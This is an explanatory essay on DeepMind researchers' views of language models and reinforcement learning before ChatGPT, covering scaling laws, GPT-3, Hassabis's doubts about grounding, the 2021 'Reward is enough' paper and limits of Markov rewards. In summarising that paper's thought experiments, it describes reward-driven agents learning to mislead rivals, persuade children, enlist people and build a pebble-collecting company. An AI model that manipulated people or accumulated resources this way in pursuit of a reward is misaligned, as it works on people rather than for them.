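# What DeepMind's researchers believed about scaling language models before ChatGPT

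## DeepMind's aims and the arrival of large language models

DeepMind is an artificial intelligence laboratory that Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded in London in 2010. They wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system capable of the range of cognitive tasks people can do. By March 2022 DeepMind had trained language models (neural networks that predict text) that outperformed GPT-3, the best-known model of its American rival OpenAI. But when OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT to the public in November 2022, DeepMind had no chatbot that outsiders could use. The evidence of what DeepMind's leading researchers expected from language models comes partly from papers and interviews of the time, and partly from recollections after ChatGPT, when the outcome was known.

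Hassabis, a former chess prodigy and video game developer with a doctorate in neuroscience, pitched the company to investors with a two-step plan: solve intelligence, then use it to solve everything else. He recalled the pitch in a June 2026 Stanford conversation, published by McDowell (2026), and explained that solving intelligence meant building AGI. Definitions of AGI vary. JPT's *DeepMind and Google*, a profile of the company, defines it as a program that performs intellectual tasks at least as well as a human. The business plan listed the idea that "language is intelligence expressed" among influential mistakes, according to UX Magazine's excerpt from *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis.

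Google bought DeepMind in January 2014. The Guardian put the price at £400 million, according to a notice from CBMM (2014), an MIT research centre that had DeepMind as an industrial partner. Google already had its own deep learning group, Google Brain, which started in California in 2011. It ran the two groups separately until it merged them in April 2023. Hassabis led DeepMind, and then the merged Google DeepMind, until August 2026, when he became its chairman and the chief scientist of Google's parent company, Alphabet, as Nolan reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (2026).

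### Learning from reward in games

DeepMind made its name with reinforcement learning, which trains a system, called an agent, by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The reward is a number, such as the score in a game. In the conversation that McDowell published, Hassabis said DeepMind started with games because they are self-contained, have a clear objective, and let an agent practise any number of times. Before that, he said, researchers had used reinforcement learning mostly on toy problems such as small grids.

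DeepMind's first big result came from Atari games of the 1970s and 1980s. Its program received only the pixels on the screen, not the ball's position or speed. A neural network estimated how many points would eventually follow each possible joystick move. The program usually chose the move with the highest estimate, then corrected the estimate based on the points it actually got. Hassabis remembered that for months it lost 21–0 at Pong, the simplest of the games. Then it won a point, and soon whole games. DeepMind published the work in 2013.

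Go was much harder, because it has too many possible positions for brute calculation. AlphaGo searched through possible continuations using two networks, one to propose promising moves and one to estimate who was winning. The first network learned to imitate human players from some 30 million recorded moves, then improved by playing against itself with victory as the reward. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, by four games to one. Its 2017 successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned without any human games and beat the earlier program by 100 games to 0. AlphaStar then took on StarCraft II, a war game in which players act simultaneously and cannot see everything their opponent does. Like the original AlphaGo, it learned from human games before playing against itself, and by October 2019 it had reached Grandmaster level on the public ladder.

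In each of these projects, the researchers had a simulator that could generate as much experience as they could pay for, and a score that showed whether the agent had done well. Human examples were useful at the start, but in Go the program trained without them was stronger. A researcher who had seen these results had good reason to think that copying people could get a system started and that learning from reward took it further. Language models learn to copy human writing on an enormous scale, and in their basic form they are trained without any reward.

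### Predicting the next token

A language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, in a stretch of text. It does this by assigning a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Given an example from OpenAI's researchers, "Alice was friends with Bob. Alice went to visit her friend", a good model assigns most of the probability to "Bob". The model's error, called the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. If "Bob" comes next, the loss on that token is about 0.1 for a model that gave it a probability of 0.9 and 4.6 for one that gave it 0.01.

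Training repeats this over billions of tokens, each time adjusting the model's parameters, the numbers inside the network, to reduce the loss slightly. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the answers. To write, the model picks a token from its predictions, adds it to the text and predicts again.

It is not obvious that learning to predict text should produce anything like intelligence, but Gwern Branwen, a writer outside the laboratories, argued that it might in the essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*, first published in 2020 and edited since. A model learns spelling and common word pairs early, and these account for most of the fall in its loss. The remaining errors are rarer and harder to remove. For example, a model might write that Janelle eats some ice cream because "he" likes sweet things. Any reader would notice the mistake, yet a model that always gets such pronouns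 right gains less than 0.02 bits per character over one that guesses. Models learn even later to avoid errors about whether a character is alive or what a freezer does to ice cream. Branwen argues that a model can remove the last errors only by representing what the text is about. Branwen admits to having found this argument unconvincing before GPT-3, because the necessary text or network might have been impossibly large. Only experiments could settle that question, and until about 2020 hardly anyone had spent the money to run them.

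The network design that made the attempt practical came from Google, though from outside DeepMind. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, most of them at Google Brain and Google Research, introduced the transformer as a system for translation. Earlier networks for text were mostly recurrent, meaning that they worked through a sentence one word after another, each step waiting for the last. A transformer handles all positions of a training text at once. For each token it computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query of one token with the keys of the others, turns the results into weights that add up to one, and takes the average of the values with those weights. In symbols, with d the length of a key,

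Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V.

In the example about Alice, the position of the last word, "friend", can give a heavy weight to "Bob", six words earlier, without passing the information through the words between. In a model that writes text, a mask hides the later tokens so that the network cannot see the one it has to predict. Because the network no longer has to process positions one after another, the work spreads well over many chips, which allowed researchers to train much larger networks on much more text.

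Training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run, is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. For each token, making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more.

### OpenAI's scaling law

In January 2020 Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, reported how the loss depends on the size of the effort. The group, nearly all of it at OpenAI, trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. The loss fell along smooth curves. For a model with N parameters and as much text as it could use, the fitted formula was

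loss = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076.

A formula of this kind is called a scaling law. Each doubling of the parameters cut the loss by five per cent. Similar formulas held for the amount of text and for training compute. Design details, such as whether the network was deep or wide, changed the loss by only a few per cent at a given size.

Small percentage reductions in loss add up when a model grows a hundredfold. The formula gives a loss of 2.3 for a model of 1.5 billion parameters and 1.6 for one of 175 billion. This means the larger model typically gives the right token a probability of about one in five, compared with one in ten for the smaller model. A laboratory could estimate this improvement before paying for the larger model, which made the formula useful in practice.

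Kaplan and colleagues also worked out how best to use additional compute. For a tenfold increase, they advised making the model more than five times larger and less than doubling the text. "Big models may be more important than big data", they wrote. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that this advice led to the development of large models such as GPT-3. DeepMind overturned the advice two years later.

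Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged that they had no theory of why the curves were so regular, and that their equations contradicted each other at around a trillion parameters, give or take a factor of ten, so the trend had to break at or before that point. The more serious gap was that a scaling law predicts how well a model will guess tokens, but not which tasks it will be able to do. A researcher could therefore accept every curve in the paper and still doubt that scaling would lead to AGI. Kaplan and colleagues called for research on whether a lower loss brings better performance on useful tasks.

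### What GPT-3 showed

OpenAI supplied part of the missing evidence in May 2020. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) described GPT-3, a transformer with 175 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. Its predecessor, GPT-2, had nearly the same design but 1.5 billion parameters. GPT-3's loss was close to the value extrapolated from the earlier curve.

Before GPT-3, getting a language model to do a particular job well usually meant training it further on thousands of labelled examples of that job. Surprisingly, GPT-3 could instead work from examples in its prompt, the text that the model has to continue. The researchers typically included between ten and a hundred examples and left the last one unfinished. The model inferred from the pattern what kind of continuation the task required, without any change to its parameters.

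Arithmetic shows the effect of size most clearly. Given examples in the prompt, GPT-3 correctly answered every two-digit addition in the test, 80 per cent of the three-digit ones and about a quarter of the four-digit ones. The next largest model, with 13 billion parameters, got about half of the two-digit additions right. Brown and colleagues checked whether GPT-3 had memorised the answers and found only 17 of the 2,000 three-digit additions in its training text. It often went wrong by failing to carry a one, a mistake to be expected from a system attempting the calculation. In a separate test, people asked to tell its short news articles from human ones did barely better than chance.

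Other results were poor. GPT-3 scored close to chance at judging whether one sentence follows from another, and it had trouble with questions such as whether cheese will melt in the fridge. Its developers also left open whether it learned a new task from the prompt or recognised one it had seen in training. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) reports that researchers found it remarkable that GPT-3's abilities came merely from more parameters and more text, and that several expected the trend to continue. Someone more interested in the physical world could instead point to GPT-3's trouble with everyday physics.

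DeepMind could have afforded to do the same. *The Scaling Hypothesis* compares an estimate of 3,640 petaflop/s-days of training compute for GPT-3 with one of 1,860 for DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero. A petaflop/s-day is a million billion operations per second for a day. By these estimates, DeepMind had used about half as much compute on AlphaGo Zero three years before GPT-3.

### From GPT-3 to ChatGPT

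DeepMind published most of its important papers on language models and scale in the second half of the two and a half years between GPT-3 and ChatGPT.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2020 | OpenAI publishes the GPT-3 paper. |
| May 2021 | Google previews LaMDA, a chatbot from its researchers outside DeepMind, but does not open it to the public. |
| May 2021 | David Silver and three DeepMind colleagues argue in *Reward Is Enough* that maximising reward could produce all the abilities of intelligence. |
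| December 2021 | DeepMind presents Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. |
| March 2022 | DeepMind presents Chinchilla, which has a quarter of Gopher's parameters, trains on far more text and performs better. |
| April 2022 | DeepMind presents Flamingo, which adds images to a language model. |
| May 2022 | DeepMind presents Gato, a single network that chats, plays Atari games and controls a robot arm. |
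| September 2022 | DeepMind describes Sparrow, a research chatbot that it keeps in-house. |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT. |

Research of this size takes months before publication, so each date marks only the latest point by which people at DeepMind had taken up an idea. The order of publication still matters. *Reward Is Enough* appeared a year after GPT-3, when its authors could have read about what text prediction had achieved.

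### When, how, and whether to release

Discussions of DeepMind's delay tend to conflate three questions: when AGI will come, which method will produce it, and whether to release a product.

A forecast of when AGI will arrive depends on what the forecaster counts as AGI and how fast they expect computing power to grow, but not necessarily on their view of language models. One researcher might expect AGI within ten years through reinforcement learning in simulated worlds and consider text prediction less important. Another might think text prediction is the right method but will take thirty years.

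A researcher could believe that a large enough text predictor would be sufficient by itself, that it would be one component of a larger system, or that it would lead nowhere. Not all of OpenAI's staff took the first view in print. The GPT-3 paper warned that "scaling pure self-supervised prediction is likely to hit limits" and suggested adding images and reinforcement learning, which resembles DeepMind's approach. Branwen nevertheless saw a difference between the two companies. In the essay, Branwen argued that OpenAI was betting that simple methods would keep improving with size, while DeepMind expected to have to discover the right algorithms one by one and would enlarge each only once it worked. Branwen thought DeepMind had the hardware, money and people, and so attributed the difference to its choice of method. This is an outsider's inference from published research, and it is weaker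 evidence than anything DeepMind's researchers said themselves.

Releasing a product raises separate questions about its running costs, the harm it may do and its effect on the owner's existing business. A company may therefore sell a model that its scientists find dull, or withhold one that they regard as a large step towards AGI. DeepMind had Sparrow working two months before ChatGPT came out, so its lack of a public chatbot is poor evidence that its researchers thought little of language models.

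## Hassabis's doubt that language alone could teach a machine about the world

Hassabis once thought that language was the wrong place to look for intelligence. In his 2010 business plan for DeepMind, he rejected the idea that "language is intelligence expressed", which would mean that a machine that mastered language was intelligent. He gives two reasons for his doubt in the excerpt from Mallaby's biography in UX Magazine. These are recollections, from conversations at a north London pub in the three years or so after ChatGPT's release.

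Large language models did not exist in 2010. The transformer was seven years away, and many AI researchers who worked with language wrote down facts and logical rules by hand. Hassabis was probably rejecting that tradition. In *Demis Hassabis*, a Lex Fridman Podcast interview released on 1 July 2022, he remembered debating senior figures of the tradition at MIT, who thought he was mad to expect advances from systems that learn. But the reasons he gave Mallaby apply equally to a program that learns from text.

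### Grounding

His first reason was grounding, the link between words and the things, sensations and actions they refer to. Hassabis explained it with a 1990s AI system whose large database included the statement that a dog has legs. If the system were shown a real dog, nothing in the database would connect the word "legs" with the pixels that make up the legs. Adding more statements, such as that legs are limbs and that animals walk on them, would not help, because "limbs" and "walk" would also need to be connected to what they refer to.

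A camera and some labelled pictures might teach a machine about the dog's legs, but Hassabis thought it would need more than that. He cited a branch of neuroscience called action in perception, whose researchers think that nobody can perceive the world deeply without acting in it. He could roughly imagine how heavy the tumbler on the pub table would feel, for example, only because he had picked up other things. He also used to ask himself how much he would know if he had read all of Wikipedia. He thought he would know quite a lot, but probably not that a dropped glass will smash. He therefore believed a machine would need experience, either in a robot body or in a game-like simulation.

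The breaking glass is the weaker of these examples. People often write about things they have dropped, and a program that has to predict what comes after a glass hits a stone floor will do better if it has learned that glass breaks. Branwen's argument about ice cream and freezers makes the same point. Weight is a stronger example, because a program could learn from text that a full bucket is heavier than a cup without learning how much force a robot arm needs to lift either. The grounding argument is therefore a good warning about robots, and perhaps about whether a machine can know what anything feels like. It is much less useful for judging which questions a program can answer in writing, a task language models went on to do well.

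Hassabis had already raised the concern about weight in August 2010, when he was a research fellow in neuroscience at University College London. In an interview reported in the Kurzweil Library's *A new blueprint for artificial general intelligence* (2010), he complained that machine learning had no good way of getting from perception to abstract knowledge, such as what a city is or how heavy something is. He planned to use brain imaging and single-cell recordings to find out how the brain does this, and to build the same algorithms into an AGI system. He assumed that a machine would start with perception and form concepts from it, though he was not discussing language. A language model instead starts with words that people have already attached to their own perceptions.

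Some DeepMind researchers tried to teach language in the way this view suggests. Hermann and colleagues (2017) argued in *Grounded Language Learning in a Simulated 3D World* that an artificial agent's understanding of language must be "grounded and embodied". They put an agent into a simulated world and rewarded it for carrying out written instructions, which required it to relate the words to what it saw and did.

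Stephen Clark, another DeepMind researcher, was working on a similar problem in March 2020, two months before GPT-3. In the abstract for a Queen Mary University of London talk, *Grounded Language Learning in Virtual Environments* (2020), Clark noted that GPT-2 and Google's language model BERT relied entirely on the statistics of text, and asked whether such models could ever properly understand language. One remedy was to connect them to images or video. Clark went further and used reinforcement learning to train an agent that could perceive and act in a virtual world.

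These agents had the grounding that text seemed to lack, but they could learn words only for what their simulator contained. No simulator covered subjects such as inflation or the French Revolution, which text does. In early 2020, a laboratory could build either an agent with a small vocabulary firmly connected to a simulated world or a language model with an enormous vocabulary that nobody could show was connected to the real one.

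### Whether human feedback supplies the grounding

Hassabis told Mallaby that grounding "was the first thing I misjudged", and that language is more grounded than he and others had thought. He attributes this to the people companies hire to test models such as ChatGPT and give feedback. Because these people have experienced the world directly, "language models learn from us how to be grounded".

He had in mind reinforcement learning from human feedback. After a model has learned to predict text, people compare several of its answers to the same question. Further training then makes the model more likely to give the kind of answer they prefer. If the model writes that a wine glass fell onto tiles and bounced, a rater who has seen glasses break will prefer a different answer.

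This cannot be the whole explanation, because much of the surprise came before the feedback. OpenAI trained GPT-3 only to predict text, without any raters, and DeepMind trained Gopher and Chinchilla the same way. In July 2022 Hassabis was already saying on the Lex Fridman Podcast that "we were so surprised by how well large models worked", and elsewhere in the interview he cited GPT-3 and DeepMind's own models as the evidence for scale.

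GPT-3 was weak on everyday physics, and feedback may have helped later models improve. But later models also trained on more text, and some trained on images. A researcher could separate these causes by asking one model the same questions about physics before and after the feedback stage, but Hassabis cited no such comparison.

The explanation is also inconsistent. A rater contributes a preference between two pieces of text, which includes no pixels or sensation of weight, so it grounds nothing by the standard of the dog's legs. A looser standard could allow that raters' judgements provide some grounding because raters have lived in the world. But people who had lived in the world also wrote the trillions of words in the books and web pages from which the model first learned. If feedback can ground a model, ordinary text should be able to as well.

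Hassabis himself has suggested that language may contain more grounding than linguists used to think, for a system that can take in all of it. He was answering Patel, who asked him in *Demis Hassabis*, a 2024 podcast interview, what believers in scaling had got right and wrong. Hassabis also offered human feedback as a hypothesis, but the explanation about language fits the dates better. It also agrees with an old idea in linguistics, that one can know a word by the company it keeps. People write "heavy" near "lift" and "drag" because of how heavy things behave, so a model that learns the pattern among the words also learns something about the things.

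By the time he spoke to Patel, Hassabis thought machines could learn much more from text than he had expected, but he still wanted them to have experience, as he had in 2010. He said models had "some sort of grounding" even when they could take in only text. He described learning from video and sound together with text as "a form of proper grounding", and imagined a further step in which a system acts in a realistic simulation and learns what its actions do.

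### The size of human experience

Hassabis's second reason for doubt was that there might never be enough text to learn from. He told Mallaby that if someone had asked him five or ten years earlier how many ways people can behave, he would have said the number was "semi-infinite", or perhaps 10⁵⁰ bits of information, so any feasible amount of text would cover only a tiny fraction of it. He would have expected a model trained on the whole internet to be "pathetic", and its builders to find that they needed many orders of magnitude more text.

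Instead, the models were what he calls "unreasonably effective". By his figures, the internet holds roughly fourteen trillion words, and systems trained on a few trillion tokens learned enough to understand nearly all of human experience. He concluded that there are only about ten trillion (10¹³) possible human experiences, and that human life is less varied than he had supposed. His earlier guess was in bits rather than words, but even at a generous 100 bits per word, fourteen trillion words come to about 10¹⁵ bits, which is smaller than that guess by a factor of around 10³⁵.

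A model can handle situations that were not in its training text, so the conclusion about human variety does not follow. GPT-3, for example, could do most three-digit additions, though hardly any of the test sums were in its training text. There are hundreds of thousands of such sums but only a few rules for doing them. The amount of text a model needs depends on how hard the regularities are to learn. It is a poor measure of how many different things people can do, which may be as many as Hassabis first thought.

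DeepMind's own successes had depended on this. AlphaGo had seen only a tiny fraction of the possible positions in Go. In the July 2022 interview, Hassabis described a more extreme case, AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting how proteins fold. He said an average protein could fold in about 10³⁰⁰ ways. AlphaFold learned to predict the right shape from about 150,000 known structures, supplemented by the best of its own predictions.

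In fairness to Hassabis, those programs had help. AlphaFold combined more than 30 component algorithms, and its designers built in constraints from physics and evolutionary biology, such as limits on the angles of chemical bonds. AlphaGo had wins and losses to learn from. A transformer that learned to predict web pages had neither advantage, so it was reasonable to doubt that it would find the regularities of human life by itself. This objection is better than the one about 10⁵⁰ bits, and only an expensive experiment could test it.

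Hassabis also may not have thought in these numbers at the time, since he offered them as what he would have said. In July 2022 he explained the surprise differently, telling Fridman that people could "just about comprehend" what it would be like to have read all of Wikipedia, but not the whole internet. By this account he had underestimated how much someone who had read all of it would know, whereas in the later account he had overestimated the variety of human life. He mentioned the Wikipedia exercise in this interview, though without the falling glass, so he had thought of it at least five months before ChatGPT.

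### What Hassabis said in 2022

According to a description of Mallaby's book, DeepMind never saw large language models as the only path to AGI, and this left it "blindsided" by ChatGPT. UX Magazine presents its excerpt as an account of why Hassabis was slow to see the significance of language models. "Slow" may be fair for the years before GPT-3, but in 2022 he spoke much more favourably of these models than the later accounts suggest.

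He gave one long interview that March, to Hannah Fry for the company's own podcast. In passages collected in *DeepMind* (2022), he called progress "pretty phenomenal" and said he would not be very surprised to see AGI in the next decade or two. He also said that existing systems had no feeling of sentience or awareness and were "just kind of programs that execute, albeit they learn". He would look for a truly original idea, such as a new scientific theory that held up, or for a system that came up with its own problem to solve. He was talking about AI systems in general, so these remarks are weak evidence of his views on language models.

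In July he was much more specific, telling Fridman that the results of GPT-3 and other large models, including DeepMind's, had shown that scale was "clearly gonna be a necessary, but perhaps not sufficient part of an AGI solution". Later in the interview Fridman brought up a Google engineer who believed the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. Hassabis dismissed the belief, but said that people easily see a mind in such a system because language is "so fundamental to intelligence". This was a passing remark, and he had also said that language was not the only form of input and output that mattered. Even so, it seems unlikely that he would have described language that way in the business plan.

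Hassabis even expected that a system could make discoveries from reading alone. He thought one that could hold the whole internet in memory at once might find connections between distant subjects, and he had no doubt that there were "huge things to be discovered just like that".

Hassabis thought AI could not yet invent something truly new. It could produce an average of the examples it had seen, and it could go beyond them, as AlphaGo had with moves that no human had thought of, but it could not have invented Go. He said he would ask a human designer for a game that takes five minutes to learn and many lifetimes to master, is beautiful, and fits into three or four hours. He saw no way to give an AI system that brief, because "there's still something missing" in systems' ability to truly understand abstract concepts and combine them.

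By 2024 Hassabis had changed his mind about abstraction. He told Patel that year that large models have "clearly got some form of concepts and abstractions", and said that five or more years earlier he would have thought this might need another algorithmic breakthrough, perhaps something more like the brain. His overall verdict barely changed, since he now called large models a necessary but "probably insufficient" component of AGI. The earlier view he described dated from before GPT-3, and the July 2022 interview shows that he had corrected much of it before ChatGPT came out.

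In July 2022 Hassabis also thought that language models were not ready for wide release. He told Fridman that their developers did not understand them well enough and lacked the tools to analyse them and the guard rails to limit what they did. He said there were ethical questions to settle first, such as whether an AI system should always announce that it is one, to which he answered "probably yes". He wanted controlled tests instead of experiments on the public, because a powerful system could do a lot of harm before anyone fixed it.

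He also still believed in reinforcement learning. He told Fridman that one reason was that neuroscientists had found in the late 1990s that the dopamine system in monkeys appears to learn from errors in prediction, much as some reinforcement learning programs do. By 2024 he expected AGI to combine large models with planning and search of the kind DeepMind had used in Go. Some of his colleagues, including David Silver, had gone further in 2021 and argued that reward could be enough.

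## The 2021 argument that reward is enough

David Silver, who had led the AlphaGo project, wrote *Reward is enough* (2021) with Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton, co-author of the standard textbook on reinforcement learning. All four worked at DeepMind. They hypothesised that everything people count as intelligence "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward". On this view, an animal or machine sees, remembers, plans and talks because these abilities help it collect more reward.

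The journal *Artificial Intelligence* received the paper in November 2020, six months after OpenAI described GPT-3, and published it in May 2021. The published version cites the GPT-3 paper, so the authors knew what text prediction had achieved when they argued that reward is enough.

Silver and colleagues objected to giving each ability its own goal, such as labelling objects correctly for perception or parsing sentences for language. Researchers who worked this way had to combine the abilities afterwards, and nobody had a good method for that. Silver and colleagues thought an agent with one goal would develop its abilities together. They also thought a single goal explained why an ability exists at all. For example, an animal learns to tell crocodiles from logs to avoid being eaten.

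### The squirrel and the kitchen robot

In the paper's formal terms, the agent is only the part that makes decisions. At each time step t it receives an observation Oₜ and chooses an action Aₜ. It bases the choice on its history Hₜ, which is the whole sequence of observations and actions so far:

Aₜ = α(Hₜ).

Everything else belongs to the environment, including the agent's own body. The environment responds to the action with the next observation,

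Oₜ₊₁ = ε(Hₜ, Aₜ, ηₜ),

where ηₜ is a source of randomness. The reward Rₜ is a single number that arrives with the observations at every step and measures progress towards a goal. The agent tries to maximise a running total of these numbers. This can be a plain sum over a fixed number of steps, an average per step, or a discounted sum in which later rewards count for less. The agent has limited memory and has to act in real time, since a lion will not wait while it works out whether to run.

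For a squirrel, the brain is the agent, and the reward might be a full stomach. The squirrel doesn't need a separate goal for each skill that helps it avoid hunger. It has to recognise good nuts, handle them, choose where to bury them and remember the places. Misleading other squirrels about where the nuts are also helps, and takes some social intelligence.

The kitchen robot's reward is cleanliness, perhaps as judged by a person who looks in occasionally. The robot needs to tell a dirty plate from a clean one and remember where things go. It would also benefit from understanding speech, because a conversation can reveal what mess is coming, and from persuading young children to make less mess.

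These are thought experiments. For evidence from real systems, Silver and colleagues relied mainly on games, above all on AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess). Its reward was zero until the end of the game, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. From this reward it learned new openings in Go, and when to give up territory for influence elsewhere on the board, without separate training in either. In chess it learned to keep its king safe. Silver and colleagues acknowledged that games are far narrower than the natural world.

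Silver and colleagues expected many different rewards to produce abilities that nobody had rewarded directly. This is a stronger claim than saying that a designer can always obtain a particular behaviour, such as writing grammatical sentences, by rewarding exactly that behaviour. They imagined an agent that receives +1 for every round pebble it collects. In a rich enough world, it might learn how tides move pebbles, persuade people to help, and eventually set up a company to collect them.

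### Why predicting text might fall short

Silver and colleagues wrote that predicting text in a large corpus had brought "significant success", including on grammar, summarising, dialogue and other problems that researchers used to treat separately. But they thought language modelling "by itself may not be sufficient" for everything people do with language, and gave four reasons.

People combine words with sight, gesture and movement, for example when two people carry an awkward object together. They use words to get results, as a salesperson does when adjusting a pitch to sell more. What they need to talk about depends on their situation, so a miner discusses whether the rock is stable and a farmer discusses whether the soil is fertile. New events may also call for language that no corpus contains, such as the most effective way of talking to people to control a new disease.

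The miner and the farmer are the weakest case, since GPT-3 could already adapt to a situation described in its prompt. The awkward object shows that a model may need more than text, but images and sound could supply that without reward. The salesperson is a better example, because a model that learns to predict sales conversations learns how both good and bad salespeople talk, and nothing in its training favours the words that sell. The new disease is also a good example, because somebody has to try a message and see how people respond. These last two examples suggest that a text predictor could gain from reward at some stage, but they don't show that reward has to come first.

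Silver and colleagues also objected more generally that prediction offers no principle for choosing actions, and so cannot "in isolation" be enough for an intelligence with goals. This is true, but with text, a program can easily fill the gap by writing what the model predicts. Such a program is an imitator, and they argued separately that imitators may be limited to what people already do. A large record of squirrels collecting nuts, they pointed out, is unlikely to show how to build a nut harvester.

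DeepMind's experience with Go supported Silver and colleagues, since AlphaGo Zero had become stronger than its predecessor without imitating human players. But a language model, unlike a squirrel, can learn from human writing, which contains far more than any one person knows. A system that combined that knowledge well might solve problems that no single author had solved. Silver and colleagues accepted that a system could generalise beyond its data to some extent, but expected the result to be imperfect in complex environments. The paper contains no experiments to test how imperfect it would be.

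### How much the paper claims

The title "Reward is enough" could mean that maximising reward would in principle produce intelligence, that it is a practical way to build intelligence, or that nothing else will work. Silver and colleagues took the first as their main hypothesis. They also conjectured the second, that powerful reinforcement learning agents in complex environments would in practice become generally intelligent. They gave no guarantee of how much experience such agents would need. They accepted that one could construct environments in which learning fails, and that a good enough agent might need "as-yet-undiscovered algorithms".

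"Reward is enough" was less consistent about the alternatives. It said that language modelling "may not be sufficient", but that learning from human examples "cannot be enough" for a general-purpose intelligence that can pursue non-human goals in non-human environments. A system could do most office work and still fail to meet this demanding standard.

"Reward is enough" also did not rule out the other methods as components. The paper allowed that an agent might learn to predict its observations in order to plan, or learn faster by watching others, and that its designers might build in some knowledge from the start. On a generous reading, a model that learns first from text and then from reward would fit the hypothesis, and laboratories later trained language models this way.

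This flexibility makes the hypothesis hard to test. TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) called it "so vague as to be almost meaningless", and complained that the authors kept repeating that reward is enough instead of offering specific evidence. *Reward Is Not Enough*, a forum post responding to the paper, identified the main ambiguity. Evolution can be described as maximising reproductive success, and it produced human intelligence, so in that sense reward is obviously enough. It is much less obvious that reward is enough for a brain that learns within one lifetime.

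The post's best example is a bird learning to sing. The part of its brain that controls the song should receive more reward when the song sounds better. The part that decides whether to practise or look for food should find practice more rewarding when the song sounds worse, because a bad singer needs more practice. A single reward signal cannot do both jobs, and according to the post, birds have separate ones. The post also argues that much of perception has to learn from prediction rather than from reward. If a frightening encounter with a spider changed the whole brain to make such experiences rarer, the victim might become worse at recognising spiders.

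Silver and colleagues mentioned both evolution and learning within a lifetime, but they did not say whether reward has to train every part of the agent. They could answer, as the post anticipated, that a system with several parts and several training signals is still a reinforcement learning system, only a more sophisticated one. The hypothesis would then survive the objection, but it would rule out very little.

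### Doubts inside DeepMind

DeepMind made the disagreement public on its own podcast in February 2022. In *The road to AGI*, presenter Hannah Fry introduced Silver as someone who believed reinforcement learning alone could lead to AGI. Raia Hadsell, the company's director of robotics, was not convinced. In the excerpts collected in *DeepMind*, she asked "where do we get that reward from", and found it hard to imagine one "so all-consuming that it would drive learning everything else".

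A roboticist had good reason to ask, because folding laundry doesn't come with a score the way an Atari game does. Somebody has to write a rule for judging when a robot has folded the laundry well.

Silver thought the question was "slightly off the mark". He answered that almost any reward might be enough if the environment was complex enough. Future systems might control satellites, sail boats or win at chess, and each would develop the abilities its goal required. But he called this a hypothesis and said he could not guarantee that powerful enough algorithms exist. He thought the prospect of a path all the way to AGI was reason enough to "try really really hard".

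Silver's answer addresses only half of the problem. A reward for pebbles might be enough to make an agent intelligent, but somebody who wants a clean kitchen still has to design a reward for that. An agent that knows nothing may also have to act for a very long time before it earns any reward to learn from. "Reward is enough" responds that an agent can also learn from other signals, such as its own predictions of what it will observe. That is a sensible response, but it means that much of the agent's learning would come from prediction.

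Shane Legg, by then DeepMind's chief scientist, suspected that reinforcement learning might have to be one of several learning methods. The evidence is thin. The Next Web's article about the episode, *DeepMind*, contains a one-sentence paraphrase of his view and does not name the other methods.

Precup's doubts are better documented, and more surprising because she was one of the paper's four authors. She told The Next Web that she and her co-authors meant to test the idea and consider it "in the context of other methods". She thought reinforcement learning could be a crucial ingredient of AGI because it learns step by step from interaction, much as animals seem to. Asked in effect whether it would be the only one, she answered "that's not clear at all", and said "a lot of other really interesting things" were going on.

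She said this nine months before ChatGPT was released, so she was not speaking with hindsight. The paper is therefore good evidence of what Silver believed, but not of what DeepMind believed as a company.

### A task that ordinary rewards cannot express

Precup and Singh also helped to prove a limit on reward. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) examined whether a designer can translate every task into a Markov reward, the standard kind, which depends only on the current situation and action.

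Their simplest interesting example has two situations and two actions. Suppose a robot moves back and forth between a kitchen and a hall, and presses either a red or a blue button in each room. Its owner wants it to press a different colour in each room, but does not mind which colour goes where.

The owner can set four rewards, one for each button in each room. Pressing red in the kitchen and blue in the hall has to bring more total reward than pressing red in both. The kitchen reward is the same in the two cases, so in the hall, blue must have a higher reward than red. But pressing blue in the kitchen and red in the hall also has to bring more than pressing blue in both, so in the hall, red must have a higher reward than blue. No set of rewards can meet both conditions. The owner could reward one of the two acceptable patterns, but has no way to tell the robot that either is acceptable.

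Abel and colleagues gave another example that sounds ordinary, in which an agent on a grid should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. They also drew tasks at random in small environments, typically with four situations and three actions, and checked how many a reward could express. In nearly every setting, no reward could express some of the tasks. This shows that the failures also occur outside contrived cases, though people do not choose their goals at random. When a suitable reward existed, their algorithm could find it efficiently.

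The best reply is to give the robot a memory. If its observation includes the last button it pressed, the owner can pay one point whenever it presses the other colour, and the problem disappears. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, a paper that Abel and Dabney co-wrote, worked out why. They proved that a Markov reward can represent someone's preferences exactly when these satisfy five conditions. Four are the usual conditions for rational choice under uncertainty, for example that preferences do not run in circles. The fifth makes it possible to calculate the value of a sequence of events one step at a time:

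value of a sequence = reward for the first event + γ × value of the rest,

where γ is between 0 and 1 and may depend on the first event. Under this formula, the first event can shrink the difference between two continuations but can never reverse which is better. The robot's owner breaks the condition by preferring blue in the hall after red in the kitchen, and red after blue.

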